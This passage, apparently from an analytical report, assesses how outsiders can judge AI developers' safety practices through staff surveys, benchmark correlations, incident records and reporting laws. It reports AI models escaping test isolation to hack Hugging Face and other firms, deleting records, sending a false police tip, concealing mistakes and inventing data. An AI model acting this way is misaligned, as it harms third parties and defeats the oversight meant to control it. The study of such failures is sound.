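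Some insiders' claims have also been confirmed after a company denied them. In 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first disputed this, then confirmed it. Specific claims like this one, or Robinson's figure of two and a half hours, deserve more weight than general judgments about a company's culture because they are easier to disprove if false.

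Some of Robinson's critics argued that people who leave AI companies over safety should disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. That would be useful, but mostly for explaining when people speak, since neither holding nor selling stock makes their criticism false. People who still own shares lose money if their criticism damages the company, so they can speak more frankly once they have sold.

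The bigger problem is that the employees who speak out are not a representative sample. Satisfied employees rarely write essays saying so, and frightened ones may stay silent. Mills's two dozen sources show that the doubts are real and shared by more than one or two people, but a reporter could find that many sources whether 5% or 50% of staff were worried.

Comparing companies by their number of public critics is even less reliable. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 employees. At the first, 100 have serious concerns and 10 of them speak publicly. At the second, 400 have serious concerns but only 4 speak publicly, because staff there are more afraid to, so the second company looks better. That xAI and DeepSeek have fewer public critics than OpenAI is therefore no evidence that their models are safer.

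### What a staff survey would need to measure

A survey of all staff, or of a random sample, would avoid much of this problem. xAI has promised to publish an employee survey, but on a different subject, important future developments in AI. The EU's Code of Practice is a better starting point, because its examples of a healthy risk culture include staff being able to challenge decisions, protection from retaliation, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking.

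Questions about what happened to people would be more useful than questions about whether they feel the company values safety, since most employees will politely agree that it does. A good survey would ask:

- whether they know how to report a concern outside their own team, and would trust that channel
- whether they had a serious concern in the past year, whether they raised it, and what changed as a result
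- whether anyone pressed them to soften a finding or finish a test early
- whether test results on the last launch arrived while there was still time to delay it
- whether they have seen anyone stop or postpone work for safety reasons, and what happened to that person afterwards.

An outside body would have to run the survey, since few people will admit to their employer that they fear retaliation. It should report results for safety teams separately, because a company-wide average could hide trouble among the few people who see the dangerous test results. In a team of six, though, even an anonymous answer may identify its author, so the outside body might have to combine answers from several years or companies.

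Staff surveys are hard to interpret when many people don't reply. If 60% of staff reply and 20% of those report pressure to soften a finding, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. A survey taken just after a public incident will also partly measure reactions to that incident. Asking the same questions after every launch would reduce this problem. It would also let researchers compare launches within a company to see whether those that staff described as rushed caused more trouble, without assuming that employees at different companies mean the same thing by "pressure".

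## Comparing companies: process grades and safety test results

Until someone runs such a survey, comparisons of developers have to rely on public evidence. One way is to check whether companies with better grades for their process have models that do better in safety tests. The Future of Life Institute publishes both the grades and the test results in its AI Safety Index, so the comparison takes only simple arithmetic. The result depends heavily on which test one chooses and how one treats a single suspicious score of zero.

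### How the index grades companies

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise.

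The reviewers graded against written standards, but the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to thresholds and another to outside audits. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the domains for an overall score. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

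Letting experts choose the weights is reasonable, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the reviewers agreed. The grades may also be harsh, since one reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the institute published. A harsh panel would probably lower every company's grade, which would affect the ranking less than the grades themselves.

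The institute also acknowledges that it relies on what companies disclose, and that it can't verify their claims or assess how well they protect their model weights. It says it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

The overall score is no use for this comparison because it already includes the test results, through the current harms domain. The grade for safety frameworks is a better measure of process, but it reflects more than the text of the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework but still got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers who had seen a company's good test results may also have graded its framework more generously, which would make the two look more closely related than they are.

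### A rank correlation, step by step

Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The worked example below uses HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University with a maximum score of 1. The example excludes Meta because the index has no test scores for its current model.

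| Company | Framework grade | Rank | HELM Safety | Rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | 0.96 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | 0.97 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| xAI | D | 4 | 0.87 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Z.ai | D- | 5.5 | 0.81 | 6 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alibaba | D- | 5.5 | 0.98 | 1 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| DeepSeek | F | 7.5 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
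| Mistral | F | 7.5 | 0.67 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Tied companies each get the average of their places, so Z.ai and Alibaba, who tie for fifth and sixth, each get 5.5. The squared differences add up to 27.5. With n companies, the usual formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 165 ÷ 504, or 0.67. The formula is slightly off when there are ties, but the exact method also gives 0.67.

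That looks like a fairly strong link, but with eight companies a coefficient has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

The index reports three other sets of tests. The same calculation gives 0.32 for AIR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse requests in 314 categories of risk, and 0.58 for TrustLLM, which covers qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. It gives 0.84 for the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, with the scale reversed because lower scores on the dashboard mean safer models.

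Only the last of these comparisons is statistically significant. If process and test results were unrelated, at least one of four independent comparisons would reach significance about 19% of the time. These four overlap somewhat, so the true chance is probably lower, but one significant result is still weak evidence of a link.

### How easily the figures move

Google's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored zero on BBQ, the part of HELM Safety that tests for social bias. Its published average of 0.87 appears to leave that zero out. If we count it, the average falls to 0.70, Google drops to seventh place, and the correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.48.

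Gemini may have scored zero on BBQ because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The test requires an exact match, and because it is multiple-choice, even random guessing would get some answers right. Mistral's 0.14 on the same test is suspicious too, and dropping BBQ for every company gives a correlation of 0.45. Something just under 0.5 is therefore a fairer estimate than 0.67, which depends on making an exception for Gemini alone.

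Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 also seems to be wrong, because the four scores it should summarise range from 0.81 to 0.85. Any average in that range would put Google fifth and raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.44.

| Tests | Published averages | Gemini's averages corrected | Corrected, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
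| TrustLLM | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Mistral has a large effect on the correlations because it came last in all four sets of tests and shares the lowest framework grade. Without it, seven companies remain, and none of the correlations reaches the roughly 0.79 needed for significance. Alibaba weakens the correlation because it has the highest HELM Safety score but no published framework. Leaving it out raises the corrected correlation from 0.48 to 0.72.

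Changing the grades can also change the result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Alibaba an F for its framework, and the next edition gave it a D-, though Alibaba still hadn't published a framework. If the reviewers had kept the F, the corrected HELM correlation would be 0.29. Even the dashboard's 0.84 falls to 0.63 if we measure process by the grades for risk assessment, which cover the testing that companies actually do. None of these figures is reliable to the second decimal place, or perhaps even the first. All of them are positive, which slightly favours the idea that better process goes with better test results, but they all come from the same few companies.

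### What the safety tests measure

HELM Safety and AIR-Bench mostly measure whether a model refuses bad requests. HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Safety frameworks address rarer and more severe dangers, and many of the safeguards they require lie outside the model. A model could refuse every request for a fraudulent email while its developer left the weights badly protected. So process grades might correlate only weakly with scores on these tests, even if the frameworks worked as intended.

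A model can also score high on refusal tests by refusing too much. Z.ai's model had the best AIR-Bench score of the eight, 0.94, but by far the worst score, 0.46, on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. It may have done well on AIR-Bench partly because it also refuses harmless requests.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers more kinds of behaviour. It averages six tests, including tests for overconfidence and lying under pressure, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. xAI's model was the least harmful in text-based adventure games, with a score of 3.9, but it scored 90.1 on the test of resistance to attacks on AI agents, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored in the low forties.

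One test on the dashboard, which consists of hazardous expert-level virology questions, comes close to what the frameworks cover. The score is apparently the percentage of questions the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic's model scored 42, xAI's 44, OpenAI's 84, Google's and Alibaba's 99.5, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's 100. The correlation with framework grades is again about 0.84, but Google, with a C for its framework, did no better than Alibaba, which hasn't published one. These scores don't measure danger directly, because a developer may also watch for suspicious accounts, and getting an answer is far from making a weapon. They do suggest that a developer can have a respectable framework and still release a model that refuses very few questions in the area where refusals matter most.

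A determined attacker will also try more than once, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. It reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold between models.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer choosing a model could substitute one safety test for another. It reports results from four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe actions in records of what an agent did. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the 18 models with results on all three of the other tests.

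The three tests ranked the models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89 out of 1. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well because it can't complete the tasks. R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

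The audit also shows that small samples can mislead. With seven models, the researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The comparison above covers only eight companies, so its coefficient of 0.48 deserves very little confidence.

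### A comparison of 20 models

Testing several models from each company helps separate lasting differences between developers from the quirks of one release. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) wrote ten rules on subjects such as self-harm, illegal activities and impersonation, and used an AI system to generate 25 difficult prompts for each. Contreras then removed 24 prompts that the system had scored inconsistently, which left 4,520 responses. The same system judged these responses and agreed with a human rater on 93% of a sample.

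Scores ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Models from the same company tended to score alike even though they differed in size, as we would expect if a developer's general approach to safety matters. Anthropic's two models were 0.2 percentage points apart, Mistral's two were 0.6 apart, and OpenAI's three were within 2.4. The test scores match SaferAI's framework scores at the extremes, where SaferAI had ranked Anthropic highest and Cohere lowest, but match less well in the middle. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google, while both of Google's models scored well above Meta's.

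The differences between models were statistically significant overall (p = 0.04), but no single pair differed significantly after Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons. The analysis was probably too cautious because it treated the large differences between subjects as noise, even though every model faced the same prompts. This made differences between models harder to detect. However, Contreras works for the company that sells the testing tool. Most of the rules also concern ordinary content moderation, so a ranking based on them provides little evidence about severe risks.

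More recent results are less consistent. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same overall score, 73 out of 100, on an index based partly on the requirements of the EU's AI Act. But the institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek's framework an F and Google's a C.

### Other reasons for a link

If better process does go with better test scores, money could explain the link, because a rich company can afford both a policy team to write the framework and a large safety team to train the model. If resources had a correlation of 0.8 with both framework quality and test scores, those two would have a correlation of 0.64 even if frameworks had no effect, which is close to the 0.67 in the worked example.

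Capability is a less convincing explanation for refusals. The companies with the best frameworks also tend to have the strongest models, but more capable models evidently aren't consistently safer. Among an initial 21 models, Wang, Han and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between scores on two knowledge tests and resistance to jailbreaks. In a larger group of 41, the correlation was still only 0.34. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable of the initial 21 tended to behave worse (−0.44), but this correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models.

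Open weights are harder to rule out as an explanation. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, and none has published a framework. Every model with closed weights scored higher than every model with open weights on the published HELM averages. Alibaba is the exception to the pattern for frameworks, but it fits this one because it keeps its best model's weights closed. The tests also don't measure the main danger of open weights, which is that anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

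Part of the apparent safety gap between open and closed models is a difference in documentation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey with a small audit of ten models, gives the four closed models an average score of 0.63 for transparency and ease of auditing, and the six open ones 0.36. The averages for resistance to 100 jailbreak attempts are much closer, at 0.34 for closed models and 0.29 for open ones, though this comparison is very rough because eight of the ten resistance figures are indirect estimates. Still, the results illustrate how a score that combines disclosure with behaviour can make well-documented models look safer than they are.

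Country is the biggest problem in comparing the eight companies in the worked example. The four with published frameworks are all American, and the four without are Chinese or French, so no statistical method can separate the effect of having a framework from the effect of being American with these data. Chinese companies also work under rules that rely more on regulators and less on public documents. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to reduce bias, but a company that reports mainly to its government will still tend to get a low grade for published process.

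The evidence that developers differ in lasting ways is stronger than the evidence that their process is the reason. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang, Han and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Formal process could explain part of this, but so could training methods, budgets, or how much each company's leaders care about refusals.

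Even a business customer who needs only a prediction can look up the test results, which are better evidence of how a model behaves in tests than any grade given to a company's safety framework. A framework grade is useful only if it predicts what the tests don't measure, such as whether the company protects its model weights, controls its models during internal deployment, and prevents serious harm once people use them.

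## What incident records can and cannot show

Incidents are the most direct evidence on what refusal tests don't measure, such as whether a developer controls its models during internal testing and whether people are harmed after a release. The record for 2025 and 2026 is long, but much of it comes from the companies' own disclosures. A developer that searches hard for incidents and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

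### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it did not intend to release. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to find the test answers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

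Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its own network. Staff connected the alert with the breach on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role the next day. The company had taken about nine days to discover what its models had done.

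The same internal service had been failing for weeks. On 26 May agents used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

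OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It had detected much of the problem before the breach, but the incident responders did not grasp its significance.

The clause on misalignment safeguards that OpenAI and the Midas Project had disputed in February came closest of any written rule to covering the breach. OpenAI argued at the time that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*, that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had that autonomy.

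But the clause concerned large-scale internal use, and OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on staff's coding work rather than research and testing. The company estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the kind of safeguard the clause required would probably have helped, provided OpenAI had also applied it to tests.

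### Anthropic's intrusions and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that it notified the organisations on 27 July, three days before disclosing the cases publicly. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

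In one case a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In another, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic wrote in July that this model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in September it added that the model had deleted records.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but one outside partner had built all the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's safety framework doesn't seem to have covered this, so the isolation depended on an understanding between the two companies that neither had adequately checked. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

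AISI found the separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations, and disclosed it on 4 August. The test allowed internet access, so the only limit was the intended scope of the exercise. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer allows this access by default.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less severe. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing a fee to access data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

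The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police hadn't known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic described the effects of all these cases as minimal. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the spam filter happened to limit the harm but doesn't excuse the late discovery.

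Anthropic had given the model written limits, including bans on logging in, buying things and sending destructive content. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that these limits "did not rule out form submissions". A ban on submitting forms would have covered the false homicide tip, though the model might not have obeyed it.

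### OpenAI's six cases, Meta and Google

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, used an access key they had found online, and uploaded files to public websites. In one case, agents uploaded a workbook despite instructions to use only local files. OpenAI's capability thresholds barely cover such conduct, so the most relevant written limits were the instructions for each task and whatever monitoring the company required during training.

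OpenAI also introduced disclosure deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. The deadlines would therefore have done little to speed up disclosure of something like the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases.

Meta and Google have also confirmed intrusions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four leading developers have now each confirmed at least one such case. This suggests a weakness in how the industry tests hacking ability more than carelessness at one company.

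The safety frameworks were poorly suited to preventing these intrusions. A capability threshold mostly governs what a developer does after a test shows that a model is dangerous, but in these cases the test itself created the danger. Companies with more formal process may run more of these tests, so that process could add to the risk unless it covers how the tests are run.

### Harm to users

Outsiders usually discover harm to users before the developer acknowledges it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The images were public, so victims and journalists noticed within days. xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and restricted it further the following week. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced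 about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

xAI's safety framework did not address this harm, because it concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The company's acceptable use policy did forbid pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. But that policy tells customers how to behave, and it did not require xAI to check before release that the feature would refuse such requests.

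The wrongful-death suits concern private conversations, which take longer to become public. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT after his death and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Other families have since filed similar suits.

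OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour already prohibited them from encouraging self-harm, but its Preparedness Framework set no threshold for self-harm. If the figure of 377 is accurate, the failure resembles the one before the Hugging Face breach, because in both cases the company's systems detected a problem but the response was inadequate.

### Why counts mislead

Suppose developer A has 10 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and discloses 90% of those it detects. Developer B has 20, detects 20% and discloses 50% of those.

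| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Detected | 8 | 4 |
| Disclosed | 7.2 | 2 |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 1 million | 4 million |
| True incidents per million hours | 10 | 5 |
| Disclosed incidents per million hours | 7.2 | 0.5 |

Developer A has half as many incidents as developer B but appears to have more than three times as many. If each of B's incidents independently has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there is about a 12% chance that none become public.

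B and A could also be the same company before and after it adopts a good safety process. If the process cuts incidents from 20 to 10 but also improves detection and disclosure to A's level, the public count rises from 2 to about 7. Anyone judging the process by that count would conclude that it made the company much less safe.

Adjusting for exposure can change the comparison again. In this example, B's agents do four times as much work, so B has fewer true incidents per agent hour even though it has more in total. The right measure of exposure depends on the harm: users for harmful conversations, agent hours for unwanted actions, and test runs for escapes from a test. Developers rarely publish these figures in a form that outsiders can compare.

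A few records do include the total number of runs. Anthropic's first three intrusions involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The second rate is almost 5,000 times the first, but the gap doesn't measure relative danger, because AISI's figure covers one capable model with open internet access, while Anthropic's covers a wide range of runs, many of which probably gave the model little opportunity to get out.

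The number of harmful conversations depends heavily on the number of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. A smaller developer could handle such conversations much worse and still face no lawsuits.

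It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same company as a single incident. One of OpenAI's six incidents was a pattern of notes telling the model to hide mistakes and invent data. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* puts these notes at roughly 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries. Another incident was agents' use of an internal service that was later involved in the Hugging Face breach, so it could count as part of that breach. OpenAI warned that the six cases don't measure how often its models misbehave.

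The public record in July shows how large the bias can be. On 22 July it contained a serious intrusion by OpenAI's models and none by Anthropic's. Anthropic's models had almost certainly broken into four organisations' systems by then, but the company had not yet looked. Its first search found three of the four cases now known, which is at most 75% of the true total. Developers that have never searched their old test records may have similar undiscovered cases.

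### What databases and reporting laws capture

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public reports of AI systems allegedly causing harm or nearly doing so. Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, and editors decide whether it qualifies and which reports describe the same event. The database works fairly well for visible harms such as the Grok images. It can't capture an escape from a test if the company never notices or discloses the escape, and it will tend to include more incidents from well-known companies because journalists write more about them.

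The database is also a poor guide to trends. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users grew from roughly 100 million in late 2023 to 300 million in late 2024. If the use of other AI systems grew at a similar rate, reported incidents per user fell.

California's SB 53 can reach incidents that never make the news, since it requires developers to report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can submit reports too. However, the law covers a narrow range of events:

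- death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury from a loss of control over a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most of the incidents above probably fall outside this list. The intrusions caused no known deaths or injuries. The Grok images were a serious harm, but not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A death after conversations with a chatbot doesn't fit easily either, unless a court treated it as a loss of control. Some of OpenAI's six cases involved concealment, but it would be hard to show that they materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

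The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A company that took seven months to notice an incident could therefore still report it on time. The state must publish an annual summary from 2027, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders won't be able to use it to compare developers.

A useful reporting law would include near misses, such as an agent that reaches the internet from a supposedly isolated test but harms nobody. Severe incidents are too rare for regulators to learn much about a single developer from them, and agents had escaped in May without breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. But reporting near misses would require developers to send the state many trivial cases, and some might respond by looking less hard for incidents.

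### Measures that are harder to distort

Four measures are more informative than a count of incidents: how long a developer takes to detect an incident, how many incidents outsiders find first, whether the same control fails repeatedly, and how severe the incidents are. All four depend partly on what the developer discloses.

| Incident | Who found it | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to disclosure | Repeated failure |
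|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 9 days | 1 day | Yes, after failures in May and June |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest | 6 days | Yes, all in one partner's environments |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About seven months | One to six weeks | The earliest known failure in those environments |
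| False police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | 11 days | A similar case on another government website |
| OpenAI's six cases | OpenAI | Unclear | Up to 11 months from event to disclosure | One involved the service behind the Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI detected its worst incident much faster than Anthropic detected any of its four intrusions, but it had help from Hugging Face, which had already announced the attack and could confirm the connection. Searching old records also makes a developer's detection times look worse. If Anthropic had reviewed only the previous month's tests, it would have missed the January case and reported a shorter average delay. The fairest comparison would cover only incidents after a fixed date, including those each developer found later.

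Developers could measure detection directly by staging incidents without telling the people who monitor for them. If they staged 20 escapes and the monitors caught 15, the estimated detection rate would be 75%. OpenAI plans something similar, with automated tools that regularly test whether its controls work. Real agents may behave less predictably than staged ones, so the true rate would probably be lower.

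The share of incidents that outsiders find first is easy to manipulate. Among the intrusions and testing incidents above, OpenAI's share fell from one of one to one of seven on the day it disclosed its six cases, although it had not become better at detecting incidents. It makes more sense to count only serious intrusions, where outsiders were first to find OpenAI's only one and one of Anthropic's five. These numbers are very small, and Anthropic began its search only because of OpenAI's disclosure, so they don't show that Anthropic is better at finding its own failures.

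Severity is less affected by the bias because serious harm is harder to hide, but victims don't always notice it, as Anthropic's intrusions show. A company's first description of an incident can also be too favourable. In July Anthropic described its first three intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September, after re-running parts of them, it concluded that its models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards believing that real systems were simulated. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder, and both companies have brought it in to examine theirs.

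Repeated failures are the best evidence of whether a safety process works, since a company that learns from its mistakes should not keep making the same one. Anthropic's four intrusions all involved the same weakness, but nobody at the company knew about it until July, so they are mainly evidence of poor detection. OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the internal service, but the repair held for less than three days. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material left over from the earlier attacks to regain administrator access to the same service. That is stronger evidence against OpenAI's process at the time than the number of incidents it has disclosed.

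## How outsiders could tell real process from paperwork

A repeated failure is evidence that a developer's safety process isn't working, because a developer with a working process would seldom have one. Likewise, a published framework, an outside review or a delayed launch is evidence of care only if it is more common among careful developers than careless ones. Outsiders can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate how much each sign should change their view.

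Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would publish a safety framework, the chance that a developer with a framework is careful is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Suppose also that 40% of careful developers but only 5% of careless ones would accept a costly delay for safety reasons and let someone independent confirm it. The chance that a developer with such a delay is careful is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. In this example, a confirmed delay is much stronger evidence of care than a published framework, even though most careful developers would not have one.

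A sign of careful process is strong evidence only if few careless developers would show it. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by the share of careful developers who would show it, divided by the share of careless ones who would. The first share can't exceed 100%, so if 80% of careless developers would publish a framework, seeing one multiplies the odds by at most 1.25, which raises an even chance to 56%. If only 5% of careless developers would show a sign, the maximum is 20, which raises an even chance to 95%.

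With the same figures, a missing framework is more informative than a published one. Only 5% of careful developers have no published framework, compared with 20% of careless ones, so the absence of one lowers the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 20%. The absence of a confirmed delay lowers that chance only to 39%.

A collection of easily produced signs is weaker evidence than it seems, because one good policy team can produce a framework, a roadmap, a whistleblowing policy and a long system card. If five signs as weak as a published framework were independent, together they would raise the chance that a developer's process is real from 50% to about 70%. Since they may share a source, the true increase is probably much smaller. All these percentages are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

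### Signs that are hard to fake

A sign of real safety process is informative only if it is less attractive to careless developers or depends on someone they don't control. Expense alone isn't enough, because a careless company can also afford a large safety conference. Careful and careless companies lose the same sales by delaying a release, but only the careful one gets something it values in return. Outsiders also need to confirm the reason for a delay, since a company short of computing power could present an unavoidable wait as caution.

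Public support for audits is fairly weak evidence of real process because it is easy to give. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a proposal to require outside reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement commits OpenAI to little unless the proposal becomes law. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with private talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A careful company could have the same fear, but the contract it signs with evaluators will be better evidence than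 its public statements.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also promised minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. Because all six companies made the same promises, outsiders can't use the promises to tell them apart, and will learn more from whom each company hires and what the auditor may see.

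| Easy sign | Version that a careless developer would find harder to show |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Publishing one specific enough for outsiders to catch a breach |
| Hiring an auditor | Letting someone else choose the auditor, who publishes without the company's approval |
| Delaying a launch | Delaying it while an outsider confirms the reason and the repair |
| Reporting good test results | Getting the same results from outsiders on tests the company hasn't seen |
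| Disclosing an incident | Naming the control that failed, and later letting outsiders test the repair |

### What an auditor would look at

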